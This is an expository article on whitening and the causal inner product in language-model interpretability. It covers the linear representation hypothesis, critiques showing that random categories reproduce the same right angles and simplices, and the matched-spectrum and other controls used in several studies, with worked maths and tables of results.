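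This matters for claims about regular simplices, which are sets of points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. In image classifiers, the average vectors of the classes approach a regular simplex late in training, as part of a pattern called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) withdraws an earlier claim to have found such a simplex in language models. The evidence was a mean cosine of about −0.10 among 10 categories of tokens, close to the −0.111 of a regular simplex, but random categories came as close or closer. The spread of the cosines is a better test because it is zero only if all the cosines are equal.

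### What whitening guarantees

Whitening a small set of points with its own covariance fixes every single cosine and distance, not just the average. Suppose n points in d dimensions are independent in the sense that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. This is possible only if n is at most d + 1. Write the centered points as the rows of a matrix X, so that their covariance is Σ = XᵀX/n. If Σ has no inverse, whitening uses only the n − 1 directions in which the points vary, and Σ⁺ stands for the inverse within those directions. The dot products between the whitened points are then

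$$X\Sigma^{+}X^\top = n\,X(X^\top X)^{+}X^\top = nP$$

P projects any list of n numbers onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Every column sums to zero, and n − 1 of them are independent, so they span all the lists that sum to zero. Projecting a list onto that space subtracts its average from each entry, so P = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones.

The table nP therefore has n − 1 on its diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Each whitened point has squared length n − 1, and the squared distance between any two points is 2(n − 1) + 2 = 2n. Neither value depends on the points' original positions.

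For example, put "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (0, 3) and "truck" at (6, 0). The distances are 3 between cat and dog, 6 between cat and truck, and 6.7 between dog and truck. The coordinates have variances of 8 and 2 and a covariance of −2, so

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{12}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 2 & 8\end{pmatrix}$$

The whitened squared distance is 9 · 8/12 = 6 between cat and dog, 36 · 2/12 = 6 between cat and truck, and (72 − 72 + 72)/12 = 6 between dog and truck. Cat and dog are no longer closer to each other than either is to the truck. Moving the truck to (6000, 0) would give the same three distances.

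With more than d + 1 points, whitening cannot make all distances equal, but it still constrains the average. P then has rank d, so its squared entries sum to d. If the whitened points have equal lengths, it follows that

$$\text{mean squared cosine} = \frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For large n this approaches 1/d, the value for random vectors with equal variance in every direction. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the cosine between two of its whitened unembedding vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.022, the same as for a matrix of random numbers.

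### The case for a causal inner product

Whitening is central to a well-known theory of how language models represent concepts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) asked which inner product (a generalized dot product) makes the angle between two concepts meaningful.

The model's predictions give no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for comparing unembedding vectors. A token's score is λ·γ, where γ is its unembedding vector and λ is the last hidden state. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the predictions stay the same if every γ is replaced by A(γ − γ₀) and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and fixed vector γ₀. The new scores are λ·γ − λ·γ₀, and the softmax cancels the second term, which is the same for every token. But A can stretch the space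 and so change the cosines between unembedding vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues used meaning to choose among the possible inner products. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king" can change gender to become "queen", language to become "roi", or both to become "reine". A causal inner product puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles.

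They proved that, under certain conditions, such an inner product also relates two vectors that represent a concept W. The first, γ_W, is the offset between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". The second, λ_W, is the steering direction. Adding it to the hidden state raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting separable concepts. If M is the matrix of the inner product, λ_W = Mγ_W.

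To estimate M, they assumed that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent whenever the concepts W and Z are separable. Their covariance, λ_WᵀΣλ_Z, is then zero. Choosing M = Σ⁻¹ turns this condition into

$$\gamma_W^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\gamma_Z = 0$$

Separable concepts are therefore at right angles after whitening with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The assumption can only be approximately true. For instance, German capitalizes its nouns, so language and capitalization are correlated in a real vocabulary even though a writer can change either one without the other.

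Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including male to female, verb to past tense and English to French. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal, and steering mostly changed the intended concept.

Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025) extended the theory to hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They gave each concept a vector ℓ with a length as well as a direction. All animal words should have the same component along the vector for "animal", so going from "animal" to the narrower concept "mammal" should not change that component:

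$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Categories such as mammals, birds and fish should form the corners of a simplex. Both patterns appeared in the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B.

### The same geometry from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics ran the published code on random categories, which should not have this structure. One contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and simplices, and so did the animal categories when the critics replaced the unembedding matrix with random numbers.

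A small example shows how the right angles arise. Suppose whitening has made all token vectors orthogonal, with length 1, and we represent each concept by the average of its words' vectors. If the animals are dog, cat, eagle and trout, the vector for "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the vector for "mammal" is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their dot product is ¼, and so is the dot product of "animal" with itself, so the difference between the two vectors is orthogonal to "animal". This depends only on one list containing the other, so four unrelated words and any two of them would give the same result.

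The critics' worked example sums the token vectors instead of averaging them, so the product for their made-up category of three tokens is 1 − 3 = −2, not 0. Averaging the vectors gives 0, as the argument requires.

The simplices are even less informative. Any four points that do not lie in a plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. Only a regular shape could be evidence, but nearly orthogonal vectors of similar length are always nearly the same distance apart, so they form a nearly regular shape.

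One of the hierarchy paper's authors replied to an earlier version of the critique, agreeing that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper added some. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens left the right angles in place, as the small example predicts. Estimating the broader and narrower concepts from separate sets of words removed the right angles from the shuffled vectors but not from the real ones.

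The small example also explains this result. If n words define "animal" and m different words define "mammal", the two averages have a dot product of 0. The cosine between "animal" and the difference is then −√(m/(n + m)), or −0.58 for 100 animal and 50 mammal words. Real animal words share a component, which can keep the dot product high even when the two lists don't overlap. The split test is therefore good evidence that the vectors contain real category structure. The shared component could still partly reflect something like word frequency. Repeating the test on random categories with matched word frequencies would check for this.

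The dispute over opposites is less clear-cut. The critics expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, but found joy words centered near zero along the sadness direction. The author who replied estimated a vector for each emotion and got a cosine of 0.22 between the two. Park and colleagues argued that the vectors need not be opposites, because some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. The critics worried that a model then couldn't be steered both ways, but the offset from sadness to joy is still a single direction, and moving along it can make joy words more likely and sadness words less likely.

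Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, computed 28 contrasts between eight languages, such as English to French, in three models. Most pairs of contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Whitening can produce this in high dimensions, so they examined which pairs of contrasts deviated from a right angle. They found that the deviations matched known similarities between languages.

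They also found that languages of one family form a simplex, but this is not independent of the right angles. If e, f, g and s are the average vectors of four languages, then

$$(e-f)\cdot(g-s) = \tfrac12\left(\lVert e-s\rVert^2 + \lVert f-g\rVert^2 - \lVert e-g\rVert^2 - \lVert f-s\rVert^2\right)$$

If the four languages are equally far apart, this is exactly zero. So the deviations are the informative part of the result, as Marinov and colleagues say. They might partly reflect shared spelling, since short tokens such as "est" occur in several languages. Repeating the analysis without such tokens would show how much.

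### Evidence that whitening reveals something

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained a sparse autoencoder on 186,032 unembedding vectors of Gemma 2 2B. With whitening, the token "Queen" activated features for royalty, women and words beginning with "qu". Without whitening, the researchers found no coherent meaning in the features.

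Whitening alone could not have produced these groups, since whitening random vectors would not put "king" and "crown" together. But the groups do not confirm the causal interpretation. An autoencoder minimizes squared error, so without whitening it uses most of its capacity on the directions of highest variance. Any correction that evens out the variance might have helped, and Muchane and colleagues did not compare whitening with standardization. Their comparison also uses hand-picked examples rather than a score, and Park and Veitch are coauthors of the study.

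### Real and random eigenvectors

To test the causal interpretation, one can keep the variances that whitening uses but replace the directions they belong to. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, did this in 17 models. They wanted to know whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another:

1. For each language, compute the matrix Σ from the unembedding vectors of its tokens, without centering, and add a ridge constant.
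2. Whiten both sets of vectors and find the rotation that best aligns them.
3. Whiten a concept direction from the source language, rotate it and undo the whitening of the target language.
4. Measure its cosine with the direction computed directly in the target language.

They compared this method with a plain rotation that uses no whitening. For the control, they kept the eigenvalues of Σ but drew its eigenvectors at random, five times for each case. This is matched-spectrum randomization. The results cover four language pairs in each model:

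| Whitening matrix | Win rate against plain rotation | Mean gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvectors | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues concluded that any benefit of whitening comes from damping high-variance directions, not from their meaning. But whitening with random eigenvectors does not damp the directions in which the vectors vary most, and whitening had almost no benefit to explain. A matched-spectrum test is most informative when the real correction clearly works.

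The ridge constant, which Acharya and colleagues set to 0.1, may be why it did not. In Llama-3.2-1B, which uses the same vectors for input and output, a typical vector has a length of about 1. Its squared length is spread over 2,048 directions, so the average eigenvalue is roughly 0.0005. If they added the constant directly, as their formula indicates, it was about 200 times the average eigenvalue. Whitening would then have changed very little with either set of eigenvectors. Repeating the test with much smaller constants would show whether the causal directions matter.

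### Where the concept directions lie

In the same study, Acharya and colleagues also measured where concept directions lie in the spectrum of Σ. They ran pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" through each model one word at a time and computed 27 concept directions from the average differences between last-layer hidden states. For each direction, they went through the eigenvectors of Σ from highest to lowest variance until they had covered half of the direction's squared length. The score is the share of the total variance that these eigenvectors account for, so a high score means that the concept lies mainly in low-variance directions.

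| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

In 14 of the 17 models, the concept directions scored clearly higher than random ones. Acharya and colleagues say all 17 show the effect because a second score, the Gini deviation, was negative in every model. But random directions also have a negative Gini deviation, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the Qwen models, so zero is the wrong reference point.

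Subtracting one hidden state from another cancels whatever the two share, which could include their high-variance components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that involve no subtraction, sparse autoencoder features and linear classifiers. They again got negative scores and concluded that subtraction was not the cause.

The numbers are less convincing when compared with those for random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the Gini deviation was −0.272 with subtraction, −0.185 with classifiers, and −0.175 for random directions. Nearly all the excess over random directions disappeared when classifiers replaced subtraction. The autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.193, while random directions in Qwen3-8B, which has the same number of coordinates, scored −0.207. The evidence is better for Gemma-2-2B, where plots show nearly all the autoencoder features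 below the random range.

A rogue dimension could also explain the highest scores. In SmolLM2 and several Qwen models, at least half of a typical concept's squared length lies in directions with less than 1% of the unembedding variance. If a coordinate is huge in the hidden states but varies little across the unembedding vectors, the difference between any two hidden states could lie mostly along it, whether or not the words form a concept. The baseline should therefore be differences between the hidden states of random word pairs rather than random directions.

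Acharya and colleagues did use random pairs for the unembedding vectors. In four models, offsets for real concepts leaned toward high-variance directions, with Gini deviations of 0.05 to 0.10, while random pairs scored −0.07 to −0.12. The researchers call the contrast between the unembedding vectors and the hidden states a dual geometry and suggest that the model rotates concepts from one region to the other.

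The causal inner product predicts a contrast of this kind, since it implies that the steering direction λ_W equals Σ⁻¹γ_W, where γ_W is the unembedding offset. Suppose two directions have variances of 100 and 1, and the unembedding offset is (10, 1), with 99% of its squared length in the first direction. The steering direction is then (0.1, 1), with 99% in the second. The dual geometry may thus support the theory that the transport test seemed to undermine. The match is loose, because the model uses the hidden state for the input "queen" to predict the next word, not "queen" itself.

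### Does syntax shout?

Acharya and colleagues proposed that concepts tend to lie outside high-variance directions because those directions encode syntax. They trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from hidden states in eight models, using 6,585 English tokens and 13 tags. Each classifier used only the 10% of directions with the highest unembedding variance, the 10% with the lowest, or a random subspace of the same size.

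| Model | Highest 10% | Lowest 10% | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% |

In six models, the high-variance directions held more information about parts of speech, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy with all directions was 78% to 86%. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, and still did when the researchers used 5% or 20% of the directions. Qwen3-4B also showed the reverse on Chinese text, so the pattern depends on the language as well as the model.

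The study's 27 concepts also fit poorly with the idea that concepts lie in low-variance directions and syntax in high-variance ones. Sixteen are grammatical, such as a verb and its past tense, and the verb concepts lay about as far toward low variance as the semantic ones (p = 0.73).

In a steering experiment, Acharya and colleagues added either the high-variance or the low-variance part of each concept direction to the hidden states. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. The two Llama models showed the same pattern at some strengths, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the reported strength reversed the order, with the high-variance part raising perplexity by 230% and the low-variance part by about 90,000%.

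### Matching the control to the correction

The best control for whitening a small set is to estimate the covariance from other items. Suppose a separate sample of words has uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 4. Whitening cat, dog and truck with that covariance gives distances of 1.5, 3 and 3.35, so cat and dog remain the closest pair. With 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, holding out half the vocabulary would change little, because each token barely affects the covariance. The right angles there come from the high dimension, so random vectors are the better control.

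Matched spectra also help test clusters. Abrahao grouped the average hidden states of tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the clusters with shuffled ones. Over the full vocabulary, the real clusters were 703 to 865 times better separated than the shuffled ones, but random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance gave ratios of 458 to 769. Across all comparisons, the real ratios were only 1.1 to 1.75 times those of the random points. This is a conservative estimate of the learned structure, because real clusters contribute to the covariance that the random points copy.

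Each control leaves some explanations open:

| Control | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, processed in the same way | The number of items and dimensions, and any overlap between word lists | Effects of the real vectors' unequal variance |
| Shuffled labels | All the vectors, and so their mean and spectrum | Frequency, length or spelling that goes with the real labels |
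| Random directions with a matched spectrum | The variances | Any effect of the real directions, if the correction is too weak to matter |
| Covariance from held-out items | The method of correction | Right angles that high dimensions produce anyway |
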